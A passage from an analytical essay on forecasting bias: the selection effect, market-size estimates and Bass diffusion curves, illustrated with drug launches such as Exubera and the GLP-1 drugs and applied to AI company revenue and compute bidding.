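Shrinking can change the ranking of forecasts when some are much less certain than others. If all are equally uncertain, it changes the numbers but leaves the ranking the same. Suppose a new kind of treatment has a forecast of $180 million with an error of $40 million, and a more familiar drug has a forecast of $150 million with an error of $10 million. The first forecast shrinks to $129 million. The second, with a *k* of 0.9, shrinks only to $145 million, so the familiar drug is the better choice.

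How much this overestimation matters depends on what the forecast is for. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on choosing among treatments in randomized experiments, separates finding the best option from estimating its value, and finds that the right correction depends on the decision-maker's aim. A company can rank equally uncertain drugs without correcting their forecasts, but it needs corrected forecasts to decide how large a factory to build.

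The correction depends on accurate estimates of two variances. Past forecasts give the variance of the errors, and subtracting that from the variance of the current forecasts gives the variance of the true values. If the forecaster assumes too wide a range of true values, the correction removes only part of the bias. In the example, assuming a standard deviation of $60 million instead of $30 million would reduce $177 million to $153 million, which is still $25 million too high.

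### Lists of expected blockbusters

If the selection effect matters for drugs, those with the highest forecasts should disappoint more than the rest. Several people have checked what became of the drugs on lists of expected blockbusters, meaning drugs with annual sales of at least $1 billion.

*Blockbuster Expectations Don't Always Translate to Market Reality* (2013), by the news service EP Vantage, reviewed five years of launches that analysts had expected to be blockbusters or close to it. It found that the products analysts had the highest hopes for often disappointed, while others far outsold low expectations, as the selection effect predicts. EP Vantage also found some forecasts that were exactly right, and it gave particular causes for the misses, such as safety concerns and stronger competition.

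FierceBiotech published the ten worst cases from the review. The forecasts ranged from 2.5 times the later figure, for the arthritis drug Actemra, to 23 times, for Relistor, which analysts had expected to bring in $865 million but brought in $37 million. Because EP Vantage chose these ten for their misses, they show how large an error can get but not how often such errors happen. Some of the later figures are newer forecasts, not sales.

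The biggest launches expected in 2012 are a fairer sample, because nobody picked them for how they turned out. FiercePharma's *Rose-colored glasses off for many of 2012's new drugs, report shows* gives analysts' forecasts of 2016 sales for eight of them, before launch and about a year later. Analysts cut their forecasts for five drugs and raised them for three. The total fell 14%, from about $8.9 billion to $7.7 billion, a much smaller disappointment than the top-ten list suggests.

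At least three lists of drugs expected to sell well date from 2004. Cook's *Forecasting for the Pharmaceutical Industry* (2016) compares the "future blockbusters" that the magazine MedAdNews named that January with their 2013 sales. He offers the comparison as a rough indicator, because drug companies have become wary of publishing their own forecasts. Sales in a single year are a poor measure of a drug's peak, since by 2013 some of these drugs may have passed their peak and others may not have reached it.

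In Contract Pharma in 2006, Derek Lowe reviewed another list, a late-2004 chart of fourteen launches expected in the next two years, each with sales potential of at least $1 billion. Five had reached the market or won approval roughly as planned. Among the others, the diabetes drug muraglitazar had been dropped after troubling heart data, and a drug for vein grafts had failed its main trial. Macugen, which the chart marked as low risk, launched on time but was selling at about 10% of its estimated peak. Most of these disappointments came from trials and regulators, so the chart is better evidence about approval than about sales.

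The trade publication Scrip did much better with drugs that had already launched. Ansell recounts in *Don't underestimate the potential of new products* that Scrip singled out five of the 23 new drugs of 2004, and four of those five became blockbusters. Six of the 18 it passed over also became blockbusters. Scrip's picks were good, and its larger mistake was expecting too little of the rest. Ansell wrote to warn against pessimism and concedes that 2004 was an exceptional year.

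Forecasters also did well in other reviews. Analysts at the data service Cortellis picked twelve drugs as future blockbusters for 2018. BioWorld reports that all twelve reached the market, and that all but two of those with current forecasts were still on course. Of five picks from January 2013, BioWorld found four still on course a year later. Both reviews compare old forecasts with newer ones, so they could miss later disappointments.

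A list of ten drugs is too small to measure the selection effect. L.E.K. Consulting finds that about half of all launches meet or beat analysts' expectations. If expected blockbusters did no better or worse than other launches, eight or more in a list of ten would still fall short about one time in 18. A fair test would need a list of dozens of drugs, fixed in advance and followed to the end.

A larger study, *Pharma, don't abandon the blockbuster drug model just yet* (Hattem, Rovner and colleagues, 2024), found that most blockbusters among the 2017–2019 launches beat their forecasts, while most drugs with peak sales below $250 million missed theirs. This doesn't contradict the selection effect, because the study sorted drugs by actual sales and the selection effect concerns drugs sorted by forecast. Suppose analysts forecast $500 million for each of two drugs, and one sells $2 billion and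 the other $100 million. The first becomes a blockbuster that beat its forecast and the second a small drug that missed, however the analysts arrived at $500 million. The study's finding on totals is more useful here. For each three-year group of launches, the forecasts, adjusted for the risk of failure, added up to within about 20% of actual sales.

### Bidding for compute

In auctions, this selection effect is called the winner's curse. If an item is worth the same to everyone and each bidder offers what they think it is worth, the winner is the person who overestimated it most. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites a 1969 sale of Alaskan oil leases in which the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million. In classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, the average winning bid was $10.01. Groups of three or four bidders made some profit, but groups of six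 or seven lost money. Bidders can protect themselves by bidding below their estimate, and they need to bid further below it when they have more rivals.

AI companies compete for scarce compute in a similar way. Suppose a block of data-center capacity is worth $10 billion to each of them, but their estimates of its value have a standard deviation of $3 billion. If they all bid their estimates, the winner pays about $12.5 billion on average with three bidders and $14.1 billion with seven. Investors and cloud providers face the same problem when they compare business plans, since the most ambitious plan is also the most likely to have projections that are too high.

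Compute isn't worth the same to every bidder, though. A company with a better model or more customers can earn more from the same chips, so a high bid may reflect a real advantage. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023, and finds that it is growing faster than OpenAI's. Anthropic's revenue has also grown faster than OpenAI's. The winner's curse applies mainly to things that every bidder has to guess, such as how fast total demand for AI will grow, because the company with the highest guess will tend to buy the most compute.

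The number of serious competitors is also small. The average shortfall with two candidates is a little over a third of the shortfall with ten. The leading companies have far more revenue than the rest, so a backer can tell them apart from smaller developers without an accurate forecast, although it might need one to choose between OpenAI and Anthropic. Many backers don't choose between candidates. Parekh, comparing $750 billion of compute deals at OpenAI with $517 billion at Anthropic in September 2026, points out that Nvidia is on both sides. A supplier that backs every candidate avoids the selection effect, but is still exposed to errors that all the candidates share.

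So far the AI record fits only half of the prediction. OpenAI had the higher forecast for 2026, about $30 billion against Anthropic's $15 billion, and has done worse relative to it. But both companies are on course to beat their forecasts, whereas selection alone would make the chosen company fall short.

### Telling selection from exaggeration

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, has argued that honest forecasting errors would be spread around zero, so the usual pattern of costs above forecast and benefits below it must have another cause. Eliasson and Fosgerau showed that choosing projects by their forecasts produces the same pattern even when the errors are honest. They conclude only that the errors of completed projects can't show whether promoters are honest.

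The most direct way to tell selection from exaggeration would be to compare forecasts with outcomes for every candidate, including the rejected ones. If selection is the only cause of the disappointment, the errors average zero across all candidates. If teams exaggerate, the forecasts for rejected projects are inflated too. Rejected drugs rarely have sales to compare, except when one company drops a drug and another buys and launches it.

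Data on Swedish transport projects come closer. *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects* (Eliasson, 2024) follows every project in the national plans from 2010 to 2022, with 292 in the main analysis. Estimated costs rose by 28% on average between early and late planning, but by only about 7% between the decision to build and completion. Even this sample starts with projects that had already been chosen for the plan, and planners seldom dropped one afterward.

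A second forecast by people who had no part in the choice would also help. In the example of ten equal drugs, a new team with its own independent errors would forecast $100 million on average for the chosen drug, instead of $162 million. Something like this happens by the time a drug launches, when it has passed its trials and analysts have made new forecasts that the company did not use to choose it. That may be one reason why the analysts' median forecast of peak sales was so close to actual sales, and why sponsors, who may reuse old forecasts, forecast too high in Austria and Wales.

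Exaggeration might also show up in how forecasts are distributed. If a company stops every drug with a forecast below $1 billion, honest forecasts should be spread smoothly across that line, while teams that adjust their inputs would produce a cluster just above it. Exaggeration and selection also reinforce each other, because picking the highest forecast favors the teams that exaggerate most. *Decision System Engineering* describes the same effect in auctions where the bidders have different biases.

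For AI, the equivalent data would be the dated projections of every developer that sought money or compute, including those that were turned down. Investors and cloud providers must have many of these on file. The projections would be easier to check than forecasts for rejected drugs, because an AI company that loses a funding round or a data-center contract often keeps selling its products.

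## Choosing comparison products and sizing the market

Forecasters base their estimates for new drugs on past products, and they tend to choose successful ones. These comparison products influence two large inputs to a forecast, the share of patients the drug will win and the maximum size of the market. A bad choice can distort a forecast far more than the 10% errors in the worked example. Exubera, an inhaled insulin, earned less than a hundredth of what Pfizer expected, while GLP-1 drugs for diabetes and obesity have earned several times their early forecasts. AI has no earlier product of the same kind, so people compare it with search, smartphones, cloud computing and the fastest-growing companies in history.

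### Matching a new drug with old ones

An ideal comparison product treats the same disease, reached the market at a similar point relative to its rivals, costs about the same and comes in the same form, such as a weekly injection. Hardly any earlier drug matches in every respect, so the forecaster has to decide which similarities matter most. IQVIA's *Using historical analogues to forecast new product launches* (2021) warns against choosing by disease alone, because a drug that arrives when patients have few treatments sells differently from one that arrives when they have several. In such cases, it suggests looking to other diseases for drugs that had the same order of entry and met a similar need.

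L.E.K. Consulting found that fast followers, which arrive soon after the first drug in their class, sell nearly three times as much on average as late followers. A forecaster who uses the second drug in a class as the comparison for the fifth could therefore overestimate the fifth drug's sales almost threefold.

MMIT recommends comparison products from the last year or two, because more insurers now block new drugs at first. These drugs haven't reached peak sales, so they are only useful for forecasting the first year. An older drug has a complete sales history, but the market may have changed too much since then for that history to apply. In Reuters Events' *3 forecasting pitfalls to avoid*, a forecaster named Gibson recalls launching a diabetes drug in Europe with a forecast modeled on Avandia, an earlier diabetes drug. The forecast did not account for a recent move by NICE, the body that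 assesses medicines for England's health service.

### Why successes crowd out failures

A forecaster who looks for well-documented examples will mostly find drugs that did well. A drug that sells for ten years leaves ten years of data on prices, prescriptions and market share, while one that its maker withdraws after a year leaves very little, and few people remember it.

These drugs are not typical. Peak US sales averaged just over $800 million per drug across 15 years of launches, according to L.E.K. Consulting's *Launch Monitor Lessons Learned*. But only one drug in five reached $1 billion, and about half never reached $250 million.

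Suppose the invented drug from the worked example has five predecessors. Three succeeded, winning 24%, 20% and 16% of eligible patients. The other two failed after launch, winning 3% and 1%. The new drug has 600,000 eligible patients, and each patient treated brings in $7,500 a year after discounts and missed doses.

| Comparison products | Average share | Forecast peak sales | Lowest and highest result |
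|---|---|---|---|
| The three successes | 20% | $900 million | $720 million to $1.08 billion |
| All five drugs | 12.8% | $576 million | $45 million to $1.08 billion |

Adding the two failures cuts the forecast by more than a third and makes the new drug look riskier. With only the successes, the worst case is $720 million in sales, and a company might feel safe building a factory to supply that much. With all five, there seems to be a two-in-five chance of selling almost nothing. None of the five drugs won close to 12.8% of its market, so $576 million is a reasonable average but a poor guide to what the new drug will sell.

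Evaluate (2025) advises forecasters to use a set of comparison products, which helps only if the set includes failures. If forecasters have already multiplied expected sales by the probability of approval, those failures should be drugs that failed after launch. Including drugs that regulators rejected would count the risk of rejection twice.

A forecaster may be right to leave out a failure if its cause doesn't apply to the new drug. But almost every failure has some special cause, so a forecaster who looks for one can exclude almost all of them. Successes have special causes too, but forecasters have less reason to look for them.

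### Two ways to get the ceiling wrong

A simple market ceiling, the number of people with a disease multiplied by the drug's price, includes many people who will never see a doctor about it. When the FDA approved the obesity drug Wegovy in June 2021, *Wegovy™ approved in the US* (2021), a presentation by its maker, Novo Nordisk, put the number of Americans with obesity at 106 million. About 30% sought help, and less than 3% took medication for it.

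At a hypothetical price of $5,000 a year after discounts, maximum annual sales would be $530 billion if everyone with obesity bought the drug, $159 billion if only those who sought help did, and $16 billion if only those already on medication did. The highest figure is 33 times the lowest, although all three use the same disease data.

Choosing the lowest estimate of a drug's market can make a forecast too low. Few people took obesity drugs in 2021, partly because the drugs available until then didn't work very well. A much better drug can bring in patients who had given up on treatment, and a market ceiling based on current patients leaves them out.

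A ceiling can also be too low because a drug later gains new uses, as some of the drugs that Kostadinov and colleagues followed in Bulgaria did. Semaglutide, the active ingredient in Wegovy, began as a diabetes treatment. Regulators have since approved it for obesity and, according to Novo Nordisk's *Strategic Aspirations 2025*, for a liver disease in the United States and an artery disease in the European Union. A forecaster who counted only people with diabetes would have missed most of the growth.

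The maximum market for a new kind of drug depends heavily on guesses about how people will behave. In *The anti-obesity drug market may prove smaller than expected*, Goldman Sachs analysts count more than 300 million people outside the United States and China who have obesity but not diabetes. They assume that 8% of them, or about 24 million, will take the drugs at the peak. If the true share is 12%, there will be 50% more patients, and past drugs don't show which figure is closer.

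### Exubera

Exubera let people with diabetes inhale insulin instead of injecting it. Pfizer paid $1.3 billion for the worldwide rights in January 2006 and launched the drug later that year. FDAnews' *Pfizer's Exuberant Ad Rollout* (2007) reports that Pfizer expected sales of $2 billion a year. Citeline's *Exubera's Problem* reports that analysts predicted "rapid uptake due to pent-up demand".

By April 2007, analysts had cut their estimates of potential sales from $800 million to a little over $300 million, and Exubera accounted for only one in 500 insulin prescriptions, Fierce Biotech (2007) reported. In July, Pfizer disclosed the drug's quarterly sales for the first time, reporting $4 million. Worldwide sales for the first nine months of 2007 were $12 million. In October, Pfizer announced that it would withdraw the drug, at an estimated cost of $2.8 billion.

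At that pace, Exubera would have sold about $16 million a year. Pfizer's forecast was 125 times as much, and even analysts' reduced forecast was about 20 times as much. These ratios are a harsher test than most in the drug studies, because Exubera was on sale for little more than a year and Pfizer hoped to reach $2 billion only later. But sales showed no sign of growing. Citeline put American sales at $6 million in the first quarter of 2007, more than the figure Pfizer disclosed in July.

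Exubera's inhaler was bulky, patients had to assemble it before use, and each dose took longer than an injection, according to *Beyond the Needle*, a review of inhaled insulins. Exubera also cost about $5 a day, compared with $2 to $3 for injected insulin. Another review, *The expanding role of aerosols in systemic drug delivery*, attributes part of the extra cost to poor absorption, since the body absorbed only 10% to 15% as much insulin from Exubera as from an injection. Patients in six-month trials coughed more and had slightly weaker lung function, although longer studies found the loss small and reversible.

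Citeline concluded that the needle was less of a problem than insulin itself. If so, the forecast set the market ceiling too high. Its estimate of pent-up demand assumed that people putting off insulin were waiting for a way to avoid injections, but many of them may have had other reasons that an inhaler would not have addressed.

Exubera is the obvious comparison product for any later inhaled insulin, such as MannKind's Afrezza. The two drugs treat the same disease and are taken the same way, but Afrezza's inhaler fits in a pocket, so a forecaster would still have to judge how much of Exubera's failure was due to its inhaler.

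### GLP-1 drugs

GLP-1 drugs imitate a gut hormone that helps control blood sugar and reduces appetite. The best known are semaglutide, which Novo Nordisk sells as Ozempic for diabetes and Wegovy for obesity, and tirzepatide, which Eli Lilly sells as Mounjaro for diabetes and Zepbound for obesity.

When the FDA approved Ozempic in December 2017, Evaluate was forecasting 2022 sales of $2.2 billion. GEN's *After FDA Approval, Novo Nordisk Eyes 2018 Launch* compared that with other diabetes drugs' 2016 sales. Trulicity, a weekly injection of the same type as Ozempic, had sold $926 million, so the forecast looked generous. Ozempic's actual 2022 sales were 59.75 billion Danish kroner (about $8.4 billion), according to Novo Nordisk's *Financial report for the period 1 January 2022 to 31 December 2022* (2023), giving a forecast-to-actual ratio of 0.26.

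Ozempic would probably have sold even more if Novo Nordisk had been able to make enough. The company's *Annual Report 2022* attributes shortages of Ozempic and Wegovy to "higher than expected" demand and limited capacity at some factories. Part of the demand for Ozempic was for weight loss, a use its label didn't include. S&P Global's *Analysts Forecast Lofty Revenues for Drugs Treating Type 2 Diabetes and Obesity* (2023) explains that doctors prescribed Ozempic for this because Wegovy ran short soon after its launch. Analysts then raised their Ozempic forecasts several times.

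Wegovy had a very close comparison product in Saxenda, an injected obesity drug of the same type that Novo Nordisk already sold. Novo's obesity sales in 2019, all from Saxenda, were 5.7 billion kroner, and the company's goal was to double them by 2025, according to Reuters' *Novo Nordisk more than doubles sales target for obesity drugs* (2022). In March 2022, after Wegovy's launch, Novo raised the goal to more than 25 billion kroner. Its obesity sales in 2025 were 82.3 billion. Novo describes these goals as aspirations, not projections, but it would hardly have chosen 25 billion if it had foreseen 82 billion.

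Saxenda was a poor comparison for Wegovy and Mounjaro because it was much less effective. In trials, patients lost about 5% of their weight on Saxenda, 15% on Wegovy and 21% on the highest dose of Mounjaro. The usual criteria for choosing comparison drugs leave out effectiveness, or include it only indirectly, through patients' need for a new treatment.

Analysts kept forecasting too little after the drugs had taken off. In July 2023, the consensus forecast for Mounjaro was $20.6 billion in 2030. Mounjaro sold $10.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $43 billion a year at that pace, according to 金融界's *礼来第三季度营收243.97亿美元超预期，上调全年营收指引* (2026). The 2023 forecast may also have included sales for weight loss, which Lilly now counts under Zepbound, and that would make the gap larger. Some analysts expected more. Fortune (2023) reported a prediction that tirzepatide's annual sales could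 top $50 billion, which now looks reasonable.

Forecasts for Wegovy, however, eventually became too high. Analysts expected sales of $13.8 billion in 2025 and a peak of $22.8 billion in 2029 (S&P Global, 2025). Actual 2025 sales were about $12.4 billion, and by April 2026 analysts expected $11.4 billion for 2026 as competition increased (S&P Global, 2026).

| Forecast | When made | Forecast | Result | Forecast-to-actual ratio |
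|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exubera, a typical year (Pfizer) | 2006 | $2 billion | about $16 million a year | about 125 |
| Ozempic, 2022 | 2017 | $2.2 billion | $8.4 billion | 0.26 |
| Novo's obesity drugs, 2025 (target) | 2019 | 11.4 billion kroner | 82.3 billion kroner | 0.14 |
| Novo's obesity drugs, 2025 (target) | March 2022 | over 25 billion kroner | 82.3 billion kroner | about 0.30 |
| Mounjaro, 2030 | July 2023 | $20.6 billion | about $43 billion a year by late 2026 | about 0.48 so far |
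| Wegovy, 2025 | March 2025 | $13.8 billion | $12.4 billion | 1.11 |

The maximum size of the obesity drug market is still uncertain five years after Wegovy's launch. In 2025, Goldman Sachs cut its forecast of the market in 2030 from $130 billion to $95 billion, mainly because it expected prices to fall faster. IQVIA's *The outlook for obesity from 2026 to 2030* (2026) forecasts a market of $92 billion in 2026, then between $105 billion and $200 billion. IQVIA's figures use list prices, so they aren't comparable with Goldman's if the bank counts sales after discounts.

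### What people compare AI with

AI companies' three lines of revenue each resemble a different earlier business. Advertising in ChatGPT is like search advertising, where the amount advertisers are willing to spend limits revenue. Subscriptions are more like smartphones, since one person rarely needs two, and the number of people who can afford one limits sales. Tokens are closest to cloud computing, which businesses also pay for by use.

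Cloud computing grew much more slowly than AI has. Amazon's annual reports show its cloud revenue rising from about $12 billion in 2016 to about $108 billion in 2024. The combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic rose by nearly as much in about a year and a half.

Most published comparisons look at whole companies. In 2025, Battelle argued that OpenAI's forecast for 2029 was a fantasy, comparing it with five years of growth at three successful companies. Google grew more than 70% a year from 2003, Facebook nearly 50% a year from the year before it went public, and Apple 39% a year from 2003 to 2008. Apple's figure is a poor guide to smartphone growth because the iPhone didn't go on sale until 2007.

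Battelle's companies were all great successes, so a forecast for OpenAI based on them should have been higher than one based on a fair sample. It was still too low. OpenAI's revenue was just under $4 billion in 2024, and growth at Google's 70% a year would have brought it to less than $12 billion in 2026. OpenAI expects about $35 billion, which gives a forecast-to-actual ratio of about 0.33.

Epoch AI made a more systematic comparison, according to The Decoder. It found only seven American companies in the past fifty years that grew from $10 billion to $100 billion in annual revenue within ten years. Tesla and Meta were the fastest, at seven years each, and Google took ten. OpenAI was then projecting that its revenue would rise from $13 billion in 2025 to $100 billion in 2028 or 2029, three or four years later.

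OpenAI's newer, more ambitious forecast of $105 billion for 2027 would complete the same rise in two years. Anthropic could be just as fast if it grows as quickly as the higher outside projections for the next year. In August 2026, You and Bye wrote that technology companies with more than $1 billion of revenue very rarely grow more than 100% a year, and that both companies were well above that rate. They also saw signs of slowing. The two companies' combined run rate nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026, but then took about four months to double again.

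Epoch AI's list shows how fast the fastest companies have grown, but forecasters can't use it alone to estimate how likely such growth is, because it leaves out every company that passed $10 billion and never reached $100 billion. They also need those companies, just as the forecaster of the hypothetical drug needed the two failures.

Extrapolating AI companies' own growth has done better than historical comparison at least once. Epoch AI calculated that Anthropic could overtake OpenAI by mid-2026 if recent trends continued, though it called this an "aggressive" way to forecast. Anthropic was ahead in the second quarter of 2026.

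### Wages as the ceiling for AI

A common argument for a much higher ceiling starts from wages. Businesses already pay people to do a great deal of work that AI can do or soon will, and they should be willing to pay for AI up to what it saves them. The ceiling is then:

*AI's market ceiling = total pay for labor × share of that work AI can do × share employers hand over × price of AI as a fraction of the pay it replaces*

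The inputs below are invented, except that the world economy is somewhat over $100 trillion and roughly half of it goes to labor.

| Input | Cautious | Generous |
|---|---|---|
| Total pay for labor | $60 trillion | $60 trillion |
| Share of the work AI can do | 20% | 40% |
| Share of that work employers hand over | 50% | 75% |
| Price of AI, as a fraction of the pay it replaces | 10% | 20% |
| Ceiling per year | $600 billion | $3.6 trillion |

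None of the cautious or generous inputs is absurd, yet the market ceilings they produce differ by a factor of six. The choice matters for forecasts people already use. OpenAI's own forecast for 2030 and Goldman's for Anthropic add up to about $1 trillion, which is well above the cautious ceiling but a little under 30% of the generous one.

The argument assumes that AI does the work reliably enough that employers don't spend the savings on checking it, and that employers can reorganize jobs so that automating some tasks lowers the wage bill. It also assumes that the AI company can charge in proportion to the wages saved. If several companies sell similar models, competition pushes the price toward the cost of running them, and customers keep most of the savings.

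The ceiling can also be too low because the formula counts only work that someone already pays for. Sales of obesity drugs were only about $1 billion a year before Wegovy, according to L.E.K. Consulting's *Future Outlook for the AOM Market*, so a ceiling based on that spending would have been far too low. AI could likewise create demand for software, advice or research that nobody would buy at today's wages.

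The main objection is that customers won't necessarily pay for a product just because it can do a job. Exubera controlled blood sugar but sold less than forecast, and at one point under 3% of Americans with obesity took the drugs that could treat it. Respondents to the AI Digest survey also predicted test scores better than revenue, but they erred in the opposite direction, underestimating revenue by half.

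You and Bye think that spending follows ability with a delay, so revenue would almost certainly keep growing for a while even if models stopped improving tomorrow. They still expect AI to become a trillion-dollar industry eventually if the two companies' combined revenue passes $300 billion a year by August 2027 and progress then stops. This is a reason to expect growth from today's level, but how large revenue can get depends on how much of the work employers eventually hand over.

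### Exubera, GLP-1 drugs or neither

Customers barely tried Exubera, but they are paying OpenAI and Anthropic at a combined rate of about $131 billion a year, so AI as a whole is not failing the way Exubera did. A single AI product still could if its maker misunderstands why people aren't buying it. For example, a business that avoids AI agents because it worries about liability won't start using them just because they get faster.

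GLP-1 drugs are a much closer match. Their existing market was small, the closest comparison products were much weaker, and new uses kept appearing. Anthropic's forecast for 2026 was too low by about the same factor as the 2017 forecast for Ozempic, although Anthropic was forecasting only one year ahead instead of five. You and Bye suggest that AI revenue may rise in a series of jumps as models reach new thresholds, first with ChatGPT and then with coding agents. If so, each threshold is like a drug's approval for a new disease.

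The comparison between drugs and AI is weaker for the future than for the past. Novo Nordisk could count 106 million Americans with obesity before it sold any Wegovy, and then had to estimate how many would take it, but nobody can count the tasks that future AI models will do. A drug also stays the same while it is on sale, so the ceiling on its sales changes mainly when doctors and payers change their minds. An AI model's successor can raise the ceiling within months, and a cheaper rival can lower the price just as fast.

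Exubera and the GLP-1 drugs are also two of the most extreme cases in the industry, which is why forecasters remember them. Most drugs fall between them. Choosing whichever seems more like AI repeats the mistake of choosing comparison products by how memorable they are.

The GLP-1 case shows that a forecaster can be right about a market but wrong about a company in it. In the third quarter of 2026, Eli Lilly's revenue rose 39%, driven mainly by Mounjaro and Zepbound. Novo Nordisk, which had led the market, expects its sales for the year to be within 2% of the year before, according to its *Novo raises full-year outlook on continued GLP-1 momentum*. Similarly, an investor in 2023, when OpenAI was far ahead, could have correctly forecast the size of the AI market but overestimated OpenAI's share of it.

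## Predicting how fast sales will grow

A forecaster who has chosen a market ceiling still has to predict how quickly sales will climb toward it. The typical drug takes about six years to reach peak sales, but many take four and many take nine. Forecasters can predict the path by fitting an S-shaped curve to a product's early sales. Early sales show how fast a product is growing but give very little information about where growth will stop, which is what AI revenue forecasters most need to know.

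### The Bass model

The best-known formula for how a new product spreads comes from Bass (1969), in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables*. It rests on the idea that people are more likely to buy a product when more people already have it:

*new buyers this year = (p + q × buyers so far ÷ m) × (m − buyers so far)*

The ceiling, *m*, is the number of people who will ever buy. Outside influence, *p*, is the chance that someone buys in a given year because of advertising, news or their own judgment, regardless of what other people do. Imitation, *q*, is how strongly existing buyers draw in new ones. The last bracket is the number of eventual buyers who have not yet bought.

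*The Bass Model*, a teaching note by Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn, uses the example of a room temperature control unit with a *p* of 0.1, a *q* of 0.41 and a ceiling of 16 million. If each period is a year, 10% of the 16 million buy in the first year. In the second year, imitation adds 0.41 × 10%, or 4.1 percentage points, so 14.1% of the remaining 14.4 million buy.

| Year | New buyers | Buyers so far | Share of the ceiling |
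|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 million | 1.6 million | 10% |
| 2 | 2.0 million | 3.6 million | 23% |
| 3 | 2.4 million | 6.0 million | 38% |
| 4 | 2.5 million | 8.6 million | 53% |
| 5 | 2.4 million | 10.9 million | 68% |
| 6 | 1.9 million | 12.9 million | 80% |
| 8 | 0.8 million | 15.0 million | 94% |
| 10 | 0.2 million | 15.8 million | 98% |

If each customer buys once, yearly sales follow the second column, which peaks in year four and then falls. Sales of a subscription, or of a drug that people take for years, follow the third column, the S-curve, as long as customers stay.

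Sales in the example start unusually fast. *Product Adoption and Diffusion*, a chapter of an online marketing text, gives average values of 0.0007 to 0.03 for *p* and 0.38 to 0.53 for *q*. With a *p* of 0.01, only 160,000 people would buy the control unit in its first year, and the curve would stay flat for much longer at the start.

Bass tested the formula on eleven consumer durables and found that it predicted the size and timing of peak sales well. But he used historical data, and Lilien and colleagues warn that such data mostly covers successful products.

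### Estimating the ceiling from early sales

Suppose two products each attract 100,000 buyers in their first year and have the same imitation rate, 0.5, but one can reach at most 10 million buyers and the other 20 million.

| Year | New buyers, ceiling of 10 million | New buyers, ceiling of 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 3 | 219,000 | 222,000 |
| 5 | 454,000 | 479,000 |
| 7 | 841,000 | 978,000 |
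| 10 | 1,300,000 | 2,180,000 |
| 12 | 960,000 | 2,534,000 |

After five years the total number of buyers differs by about 3%, although one market is twice the size of the other. A good advertising campaign or a late delivery could easily hide a 3% difference. The size of the market noticeably affects sales only once a fair share of the eventual buyers have bought.

Forecasters who use early sales data to estimate the ceiling on the number of buyers tend to put it too low. Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and systematic change in the parameter estimates of macro-level diffusion models*, noted that the estimate is often close to the number of people who have already bought. They fitted the Bass model to twelve innovations, adding later data step by step. With each 10% increase in the number of buyers observed, the estimated ceiling rose by about 5% and the estimated imitation rate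 fell by about 10%.

Van den Bulte and Lilien found the same drift in data they simulated from the Bass model, where they knew the true values. Under realistic conditions, the estimated ceiling could be 20% too low and the imitation rate 30% too high. A forecaster using those estimates would expect sales to rise faster and level off sooner than they really will. More flexible versions of the model made the drift larger in a test on six innovations. However, Bemmaor and Lee (2002), in *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates*, found that estimates can drift the opposite way, depending on how lopsided the growth curve is.

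*The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model* (Baek, Farias and colleagues, 2020) proves that when imitation drives most purchases, no unbiased method can pin down the total number of eventual buyers, *m*, until at least two-thirds of the way to the moment when new buyers arrive fastest. A forecaster needs data on at least about *m*^(2/3) buyers, which is 10,000 in a market of a million. That is only 1% of the market, but a product that starts with one customer and keeps doubling needs about 13 doublings to reach 10,000 and about 20 to reach a million.

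In the example with a ceiling of 10 million, new buyers peak in year ten, so the forecaster must wait until about year seven. Baek and colleagues found the same pattern in Amazon sales data and in COVID-19 case counts, which follow similar equations. They also found that the imitation rate is easy to learn early.

Forecasters can get around the limit by estimating the ceiling from data other than sales. Lilien and colleagues recommend surveying people about what they intend to buy and using sales data only to estimate *p* and *q*. A drug forecaster can count patients instead, though this carries the risks that Exubera and Wegovy illustrate.

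### How long drugs take to reach their peak

Most drug forecasters base the shape of a new drug's sales curve on earlier drugs. Robey and David (2017), in *Drug launch curves in the modern era*, studied American unit sales of the 70 prescription drugs that the FDA approved from 2000 to 2002. They dropped nine whose sales peaked in the first year or in the last year of the data. The median time to peak for the other 61 was about six years, and the middle half took four to nine years.

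Robey and David also rescaled each drug's history to six years and took the median share of peak sales in each year. The table applies these medians to the hypothetical drug with peak sales of $900 million and shows the three-year path from the Analytics Vidhya example for comparison.

| Year on sale | Median share of peak | Range for the middle half of drugs | Invented drug, median curve | Invented drug, three-year path |
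|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 5–21% | $99 million | $450 million |
| 2 | 31% | 20–41% | $279 million | $765 million |
| 3 | 58% | 41–67% | $522 million | $900 million |
| 4 | 76% | 66–85% | $684 million | $900 million |
| 5 | 89% | 85–96% | $801 million | $900 million |
| 6 | 100% | | $900 million | $900 million |

Over the first three years, the drug on the median curve sells $900 million, while the forecast on the three-year path is $2.1 billion. Even though the peak forecast is exactly right, forecast sales are 4.5 times actual sales in the first year, 2.7 times in the second and 1.7 times in the third.

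The errors in real forecasts by Austrian sponsors and American analysts grew over the first three years, whereas expecting the peak too early would make them shrink. So forecasters more likely expect too high a peak, or too much growth after a decent first year.

An older study suggested that the first drug in a class takes about eight years to reach peak sales and later ones take three to four. Robey and David expected to confirm this but found no statistically significant difference between the 25 drugs they classed as pioneers and the 36 followers. Times to peak vary so widely that a sample this small could easily miss a real difference. They also point out that a curve based on drugs launched around 2000 may not fit drugs launched now. Six years is probably a slight underestimate, because they dropped drugs whose sales were still climbing when the data ended.

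L.E.K. Consulting found a similar pace in a larger and more recent sample. Drugs reached about half of peak sales by the third year on average, and cancer drugs did so by the end of the second. L.E.K. also found that early sales strongly predict the peak. This doesn't contradict the research on the Bass model, because L.E.K. was comparing many drugs with one another. A drug that sells $300 million in its third year will nearly always reach a higher peak than one that sells $10 million, but its third-year sales don't determine how high that peak will be.

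On Robey and David's curve, third-year sales of $300 million imply a peak of about $360 million for a drug that peaks in year four and about $970 million for one that peaks in year nine. First-year sales are a much weaker guide to the peak. Even if the forecaster knows that the peak will come in year six, first-year sales of $50 million imply peak sales anywhere from about $240 million to $1 billion for the middle half of drugs.

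### Late launches

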